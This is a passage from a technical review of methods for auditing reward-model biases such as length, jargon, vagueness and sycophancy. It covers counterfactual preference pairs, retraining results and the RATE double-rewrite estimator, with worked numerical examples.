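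Skew is how often the version with more of the feature wins, and the human skew is the average of hᵢ. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree. This measure uses only the winner of each pair, whereas miscalibration usually means that predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies.

One of the paper's sample pairs answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short version reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long version makes the same three points in 41 words. Suppose a reward model gives the short version 1.2 points and the long one 1.9, and two of three people choose the short one. Then Δs is 0.7 and h is 0, so the pair adds one case to both the skew count and the miscalibration count, as it would if Δs were only 0.01.

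The pair also shows how hard it is to change only one feature. The long version contains more information: it names jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with the jargon "muscular fortification", so someone who chose the short version might have objected to the wording.

Skew partly determines miscalibration. If a reward model has skew m and people have skew h, they disagree on at least |m − h| of the pairs. If their choices are independent, they disagree on m(1 − h) + h(1 − m) of them. A reward model can therefore have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs.

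### Results for each feature

The table shows averages over the four reward models. The last column is the share of pairs on which all three people agreed, after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits. It is calculated from the study's agreement rates.

| Feature | Reward-model skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Unanimous human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 42% |
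| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below human | About 50% | 40.6% | 22% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% | 57% |

The upper limit for length follows from the other figures and the average miscalibration of 39.4%.

People chose the longer version in only a third of the pairs, although arena voters usually choose longer answers. This is probably because longer answers in an arena tend to contain more information, while most of the added text here was padding. The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time. With about 90 pairs, the margin of error is around 10 points, so this preference for length is barely distinguishable from indifference. It is clearer that the reward models didn't share people's dislike of padding.

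Human judgments about length are also noisy. Three people choosing at random between two versions would agree unanimously 25% of the time, or 14% if they also chose ties at random and the researchers removed the same cases. The unanimous agreement rates of 16% for length and 22% for sycophancy fall within this range. A reward model that always chose the shorter version, which people generally prefer, would still disagree with the recorded majority on 34% of the length pairs. Most of the length miscalibration could therefore come from differences between individual annotators.

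Vagueness produced a larger and more consistent difference. The gaps between human and reward-model skew add up to 102.5 points across the five features, and length and jargon account for 53 of those points. Structure and sycophancy had small gaps, so vagueness probably accounts for 40 points or more. If so, the human judges chose the vague version in about a fifth of the pairs or fewer, while the reward models chose it in 61%.

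This difference is harder to attribute to noise, since the judges were unanimous on 57% of the pairs. But the judges were also the researchers who had defined vagueness as a flaw and chosen questions where it should count as one. The vague version also mentions many aspects of the subject, while the specific one explains a single aspect, and a newcomer might reasonably want the overview. Judgments from independent specialists would show whether the specific answers were better for the people who need them.

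The language-model judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided.

### The human majority as a standard

The study's main advantage over regressions on ordinary data is that people and reward models judged the same pairs. Differences between the human and reward-model weights therefore can't come from differences in the prompts or the range of answers, as they might if the two sets of weights came from different datasets.

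Whether a reward model is wrong to disagree with most human judges still depends on who the judges are. GPT-4o wrote the jargon versions for "a technically proficient audience", but members of the general public compared them with plain ones. Their preference for plain language is a better standard for a public chatbot than for an assistant used by engineers.

People and reward models can also share a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly favor certain formats, including lists, links, bold text and emoji. The low miscalibration for structure shows that the reward models matched people's preference for structured answers, but those answers may not have been more useful.

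A comparison like this covers only the features someone chose to edit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a search in which a language model repeatedly proposes and refines candidate biases. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often mistakenly favors responses with redundant spacing or made-up content, which the five features don't cover.

### Whether reward models amplify their training data

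Bharadwaj and colleagues next looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. They counted tokens to measure length, searched for phrases such as "Great question!" to detect sycophancy, and had GPT-4o label the other features. When only one answer was structured, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in their training data into stronger, misaligned preferences. As evidence, they report that the features' average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, which they describe as nearly three times as predictive. But the correlations have opposite signs, so on average the reward model favored features that these people disfavored, rather than exaggerating their preferences. Both figures also come from the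 counterfactual pairs, so neither measures a pattern in the training data.

The correlations mostly give the same information as the skews. If a feature is either present or absent, and each version comes first equally often, the correlation equals 2 × skew − 1. For length, the human skew of 33.7% corresponds to a correlation of −0.33, and the reward models' skew of 60.1% corresponds to +0.20.

A test of amplification has to compare the training labels with the reward models' choices, and that comparison gives mixed results:

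- For structure, the rate rises from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the reward models' choices.
- For jargon, it falls from 54.4% to 47.5%.
- For length and vagueness, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in the human judgments of the counterfactual pairs, where people tended to reject the longer and vaguer versions. The reward models' preference for these versions is therefore unlikely to be an exaggerated copy of the labels.

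Even the result for structure doesn't establish amplification. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a weight of 0.64 in log-odds. If a reward model learned exactly this weight and compared two answers that differed only in structure, the structured answer would always score 0.64 points higher. Because the skew counts only which answer scores higher, it would be 100%. To test for amplification, an auditor could take new pairs from the same collection, put the reward gaps on a log-odds scale, and compare the feature weights in the gaps with those in the labels.

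### Retraining on counterfactual examples

The researchers then tried to remove the unwanted preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature. For structure and for jargon, they also added 250 ordinary arena examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

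| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between human and reward-model skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed essentially the same. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 examples of each, reduced skew to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, but lowered RewardBench accuracy by roughly 0.9% on average.

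Miscalibration clearly drops only for jargon and vagueness. The intervals treat the results before and after retraining as independent samples, although both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis could be more precise.

The jargon result shows why it is useful to measure both skew and miscalibration. After retraining, the reward models' skew was 21.7%, almost the same as the human 20.9%. If their choices were unrelated to people's, those rates would produce a miscalibration of 34%, and the actual figure was at least 33%. The reward models had learned to choose jargon less often, but there was little sign that they had learned when people prefer it. Always choosing the plain version would have reduced miscalibration to 20.9%.

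This may be because the answer with the added feature always loses in the training examples. That teaches a general penalty, which helps if people usually dislike the feature but can overcorrect if they don't. Structure skew started level with the human rate, and retraining pushed it below that rate. GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions for the training examples and the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to recognize its way of adding jargon or vagueness. The improvement could be smaller on answers that are naturally vague.

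### Testing whether length decided a comparison

Skew measures preference between two versions that are otherwise almost equal. A tiny reward for length can produce a skew of 100% on such pairs, yet seldom change which of two different answers wins. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) tested the effect of length on ordinary pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. For example, if a reward model prefers a 300-token answer A to an 80-token answer B, they replace A with an 80-token version that is meant to keep its content. They count a flip if B now wins.

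Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write several versions of each answer at different lengths. It lengthened answers with filler, redundant phrases or repeated sentences, and shortened them by removing such text or summarizing. In 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%, more than half of the substitutions changed the reward model's choice. Kim and colleagues classify these pairs as length-biased, but no one judged whether the original choices were wrong. If shortening the preferred answer removed a useful explanation, the other answer deserved to win the new comparison. When two answers have nearly equal scores, any change in wording can also easily flip the choice.

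The researchers filtered the rewrites with a classifier that checks whether two texts have the same meaning. They trained it on the rewrites themselves, labelling each as equivalent or different according to the instruction that had produced it. The filter kept about 99% of the rewrites. It could catch rewrites that were unusual for their type, but it couldn't reliably detect a mistake that GPT-4o-mini made often.

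The study also includes the reverse pairs, where the content changes but the length stays about the same. In one example, a musician's "fourth studio album" becomes his fifth. These pairs are a useful control, since a reward model's scores could stop depending on length because they no longer depend on any feature of the answer. However, the method treats the changed answer as worse, even though some changes add relevant detail. One changed answer names two of the musician's hit songs, which could make it better than the original.

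Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 412,000 examples of both kinds. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on arena pairs in which voters had preferred a much shorter answer. Because the votes determined which pairs entered the test, a perfect judge of quality would not score 100%. Still, the change shows that the model no longer strongly favored the longer answer.

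There is less evidence that the retrained model learned to recognize better content. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6% after retraining, but guessing would give 50%. The original model scored 71.8% on chat questions and 33.4% on safety questions, while the retrained one scored between 49% and 53% in all four categories. Retraining seems to have removed a rule that helped on some questions and hurt on others, without adding much in its place.

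The results were better when the researchers trained language models against the two reward models and compared their answers with Llama 2's. With the retrained reward model, answers were 45% shorter and won 32.6% of comparisons, up from 28.5%, though that increase is within the margin of error for the 805 instructions that AlpacaEval normally uses. The win rate adjusted for length rose much more, from 19.0% to 37.2%. Much of the length that the original reward model had encouraged was evidently unnecessary, since the shorter answers won no less often.

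## Measuring a reward model's response to rewritten text

Language models wrote both versions of the counterfactual pairs in the previous section, so a reward model's response to any accidental change in a rewrite could look like a preference for the feature under study. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows how these changes distort an audit and gives a method for cancelling many of them. The method needs no human choices because it measures only the reward model's response.

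### The average effect of an attribute

RATE treats an attribute as present or absent, so an auditor interested in length first has to set a threshold between short and long. Let y(1) be a version of an answer that has the attribute and y(0) a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. If r is the reward for an answer to prompt x, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\,\big],$$

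where the average covers all the prompts and answers in the audit set. Each answer exists in only one of its two versions. The auditor can score that one and has to estimate the score of the other.

The naive estimate avoids this problem by comparing different answers. It subtracts the mean reward of answers that lack the attribute from the mean reward of those that have it. For example, long answers might average 3.0 points and short ones 2.0. If shortening the long answers and changing nothing else would lower their average only to 2.8, length accounts for just 0.2 of the 1.0 difference. The other 0.8 comes from other differences between the two groups, such as quality, which the estimate doesn't control for.

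Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for long and short answers. One estimate is how much reward long answers would lose if they became short, and the other is how much short answers would gain if they became long. The two can differ, as they would if a reward model's scores, like the French voters' choices, depended on extra length mainly in short answers.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

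One way to get the missing version is to ask a language model to write it. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else". It still made other changes, such as correcting typos, which it nearly always did whichever attribute it was supposed to alter.

The paper's appendix shows how unintended changes in a rewrite can affect the scores. In one set of samples, the attribute appears to be whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. One review began with "Imagine" and contained scrambled words such as "aer" and "yoru". GPT-4o replaced "Imagine" with "Picture" and also corrected the spelling. The score from ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the study, rose from 0.064 to 0.096. Comparing the original with its rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 0.032 points.

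Rewriting can also change the content. In one sample, the task was to make an answer more positive. The original answer asked the user what "task rabbit" meant, but the rewrite explained the service, so sentiment hardly accounts for the resulting gain of 0.031 points.

As in *RATE*, rewriting itself seems to affect scores in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which measured how language models that review scientific papers respond to changes in rhetoric. Among papers with low original ratings, presenting the evidence more negatively raised the presentation score by 0.25 points on average, and presenting it more positively raised the score by 0.19. Opposite changes should not both help, so the rewrites probably shared some other improvement. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since papers with unusually low scores tend to score higher when a noisy judge scores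 them again.

*Compared to What?* (2026) calls every such edit a compound treatment, meaning that it combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. When the researchers changed a patient's gender in medical exam questions, a language model's answers changed in 14.9% of cases. The paper argues that this figure doesn't show that the model is especially sensitive to gender, and proposes comparing it with the rate for paraphrases of similar size to see whether the edit has more effect than ordinary rewording. RATE is instead meant to remove the effect of rewording from the estimate.

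### Comparing two rewritten texts

RATE rewrites every answer twice. A long answer becomes short and then long again, while a short answer becomes long and then short again. The auditor scores the two rewritten texts and ignores the original. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite that adds the attribute and Re(y, 0) one that removes it. The estimate for a single answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,} \\[4pt] r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks it.} \end{cases}$$

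The estimated effect is the average of δ over all answers. In the review that began with "Imagine", the second rewrite restored that word but not the typos, and it scored 0.095. The double-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore about −0.001 instead of −0.032.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for length, and correcting an answer's typos adds 0.5 points. The first rewrite corrects all the typos, so the second has none left to correct.

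| | Long original | Short original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | 3.3 (short) | 2.7 (long) |
| Second rewrite | 3.5 (long) | 2.5 (short) |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 3.0 − 3.3 = −0.3 | 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2 | 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2 |

The double-rewrite estimate is right for both answers. The single-rewrite estimates are wrong in opposite directions, so they would average to the correct 0.2 in an audit set with equal numbers of long and short answers. But if 80% of the answers were short, the average would be 0.5. Even with equal numbers, the average would be wrong if short answers contained more typos. For example, if correcting a long answer added only 0.1, its single-rewrite estimate would be 0.1 and the average of the two would be 0.4.

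Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea when they built each counterfactual pair from two rewrites. In RATE, Reber and colleagues apply it to existing answers in both directions and prove when the errors cancel.

### When the cancellation works

The proof divides an answer's features into three groups: the attribute t, features z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features e that it may change (such as grammar). It rests on two assumptions:

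1. After a rewrite, the features in e follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changed. GPT-4o may correct typos, but it must not do so more often when it lengthens an answer than when it shortens one.
2. The reward is a sum, f(x, t, z) + g(x, e), so the reward for good grammar doesn't depend on the answer's length.

For a long original, the second rewrite minus the first is then

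$$f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z) + g(x,e_2) - g(x,e_1),$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the changeable features after each rewrite. By the first assumption, the last two terms have the same expected value and cancel on average. What remains is the effect of the attribute. If the auditor used the original instead of the second rewrite, its own grammar would take the place of e₂, and nothing would cancel the difference.

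The first assumption fails if changing the attribute in one direction also changes something else. In another of the paper's sentiment samples, the original listed what a degree in criminal justice could do for a student. To make the answer negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which reversed the meaning. The second rewrite restored it. The original scored 0.107, the first rewrite 0.039 and the second 0.109. Comparing the two rewrites gives an apparent sentiment effect of 0.070, about the same as the 0.068 from comparing the original with the first rewrite. Both estimates include the effect of the change in meaning as well as any effect of tone.

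A different error occurs when the first rewrite removes content that the second doesn't restore. One answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s and scored 0.102. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s", which scored 0.059. When asked to make this helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction but no list, which scored 0.068. The double-rewrite estimate for helpfulness is 0.009, compared with 0.043 for the single rewrite. The single rewrite is probably closer to the truth, because the double one compares two answers without any songs. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o didn't see the prompt when it rewrote an answer, and that this could be a problem for attributes such as helpfulness.

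A violation of the second assumption is harder to notice by reading the rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for length in clean text and nothing for length in text full of typos. If half of the original answers are full of typos, the average effect of length across all the original answers is 0.1. Both rewritten versions of every answer are clean, so RATE would report 0.2, which is correct for text in GPT-4o's style but not for the original answers.

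Some errors change the separate estimates for long and short answers but not the overall average. If the second rewrite in the earlier example added another 0.1 points of polish, the estimate would rise to 0.3 for the long original and fall to 0.1 for the short one. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the average would still be 0.2.

### Tests with an expected answer

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE where they could predict the effect. As the reward model, they used DistilBERT, a small classifier that scores how positive a film review from IMDB is. Since it does so accurately, length should have almost no effect on its scores. They drew 11 samples of 9,148 reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with sentiment, from a first sample where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to a last one where every positive review was long and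 every negative one was short.

If the classifier gave 1 to every positive review and 0 to every negative one, the naive length effect would be 0 in the first sample and 1 in the last. It would be 0.5 halfway between them, where 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones are long. The actual naive estimate also grew as length and sentiment became more correlated, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

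A second test measured how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several qualities. The researchers gradually strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. They didn't know how large the effect of helpfulness would be, but they expected it to be positive and to stay the same as the correlation increased. The naive estimate rose, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate varied less than the single-rewrite estimate.

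This second test is weaker evidence than the first because an estimator can be wrong by the same amount in every sample. That would happen if GPT-4o regularly failed to restore lost content. The film-review test can detect a constant error because it has an expected answer, an effect near zero, but the researchers assume this answer and don't measure it.

### Length and other attributes in reward models

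The researchers then applied the method to three reward models: FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX was much more accurate when the better answer was longer. OffsetBias's developers designed it to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length bias. The texts came from IMDB, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF and ELI5, a collection of explanations written for laypeople, and the attributes were length, sentiment, helpfulness and complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

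The naive estimate overstated FsfairX's response to length, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reports of length bias may mostly reflect flawed evaluations. In the preprint, they conclude that OffsetBias removed the remaining length bias but began to penalize complexity, while ArmoRM avoided both problems. The results are consistent with the earlier accuracy figures for FsfairX, because those came from pairs of answers that differed in much more than length.

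The paper presents these estimates as bar charts, but its appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for small random samples of texts. The table shows all three methods' estimates for these samples.

| Attribute | Sample | Naive | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 explanations from ELI5 | +0.014 | +0.019 | +0.002 |
| Sentiment | 8 film reviews from IMDB | −0.003 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
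| Helpfulness | 8 answers from HelpSteer | +0.064 | +0.033 | +0.004 |
| Complexity | 10 answers from HelpSteer | – | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Beginning with a vowel | 10 film reviews from IMDB | −0.020 | −0.004 | +0.001 |

The samples are too small for reliable estimates. The naive estimate for helpfulness depends on a single unhelpful answer, and the complexity sample contains no complex originals to compare. But the samples do show how much the methods' estimates can differ. The scores of the eight original explanations have a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the single-rewrite estimate for length is about 0.7 standard deviations and the double-rewrite estimate is less than 0.1. The standard error of the double-rewrite estimate is about 0.003, so the sample is consistent with length having no effect.

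The disagreement over length comes mainly from the short originals. After two rewrites they were short again, but they scored 0.025 points higher on average. Some had been sloppy. One, for example, began without a capital letter and repeated the word "first". The single-rewrite method counts this improvement as a reward for length. The four long originals scored 0.009 points lower after two rewrites, possibly because shortening had removed details that the second rewrite didn't restore.

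The small double-rewrite estimate for helpfulness should be treated with caution. It averages almost exactly zero for the seven helpful originals, which would suggest that helpfulness has little effect on ArmoRM's scores, but some of the rewrites appear to have failed. The first rewrite of a summary of treatments for anxiety was "There are pills and talking", and the second was a request for more details about what the user needed. Another answer has identical scores for all three versions, so GPT-4o probably returned it unchanged. An auditor has to read a sample of the rewrites to find failures like these, because the formula doesn't reveal them.

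### What it means to change length

Lengthening a text in different ways amounts to different interventions. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests a measure of progress in conversations with three kinds of padding: text from unrelated answers, repetition of points already made, and new relevant material from other answers to the same question. The first two barely changed the measure, while the third raised it substantially. A reward model could respond just as differently to the three, in which case a single "length" effect would depend on how the auditor lengthened the answers.

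*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which doesn't depend on length (consistency, for example), and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. On this view, adding uninformative words is a different change from adding informative ones, even if both add the same number of tokens.

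RATE's instruction to change nothing but length seems to call for the first kind of change, but GPT-4o didn't always comply. One explanation in the ELI5 sample listed "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it, this point kept an added detail, that such drives suit compact devices.

The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates can therefore measure different things. Suppose that lengthening an answer adds wordier phrasing worth 0.1 points and a useful example worth 0.4, and that shortening it again removes the phrasing but keeps the example. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.5 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.1. Rewriting twice cancels any change in content that the second rewrite doesn't undo, so it tends to measure the reward for wordiness. An auditor who wants to know whether a model rewards padding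 needs the double-rewrite estimate. Someone who wants to predict what happens when a language model learns to write longer answers may need the single-rewrite estimate, since the training could add both wordier phrasing and useful content.

The instruction doesn't specify how much longer a text should become. An explanation of why people shake their limbs after stretching had about 70 words originally, 117 after the first rewrite and 56 after the second. Its scores were 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the first rewrite with the original, is +0.013 for about 46 extra words. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the first rewrite with the second, is −0.011 for 61. To compare results across rewriters or with regression feature weights, an auditor should record the change in tokens along with the change in reward.

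The choice of rewriter can change the direction of a measured effect. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) measured how the verbosity of written reasoning affects a language model's accuracy, using rewrites by the model itself and by another model, Qwen3-32B. The two estimates had opposite signs in 18 of 52 comparisons. The most verbose rewrites by Qwen3-32B were 17% to 45% longer at the median, so part of the disagreement may come from the size of the change rather than its style. Repeating an audit with a second rewriter would show whether its conclusions depend on the first.

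Better control over the text could reduce some of these problems. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to steer a language model toward texts that vary in a chosen feature, then adjust statistically for other properties of the text. An auditor using this approach would still have to decide which of those properties belong to the feature, for example whether to count information as part of length.

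The same ambiguity arises when people are the judges. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged pairs of texts again after researchers reversed which text was longer. The better text was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The paper attributes half of the drop in the better text's win rate to length, but notes that this calculation doesn't separate length bias from substantive quality. Shortening the better text may have removed part of what made it better.

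Even a precise estimate of how wordiness affects a reward model's scores doesn't show whether people would endorse that effect. Most of the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the shorter version when the longer one mostly added padding, so a reward model whose scores didn't change with padding would treat it more leniently than they did.
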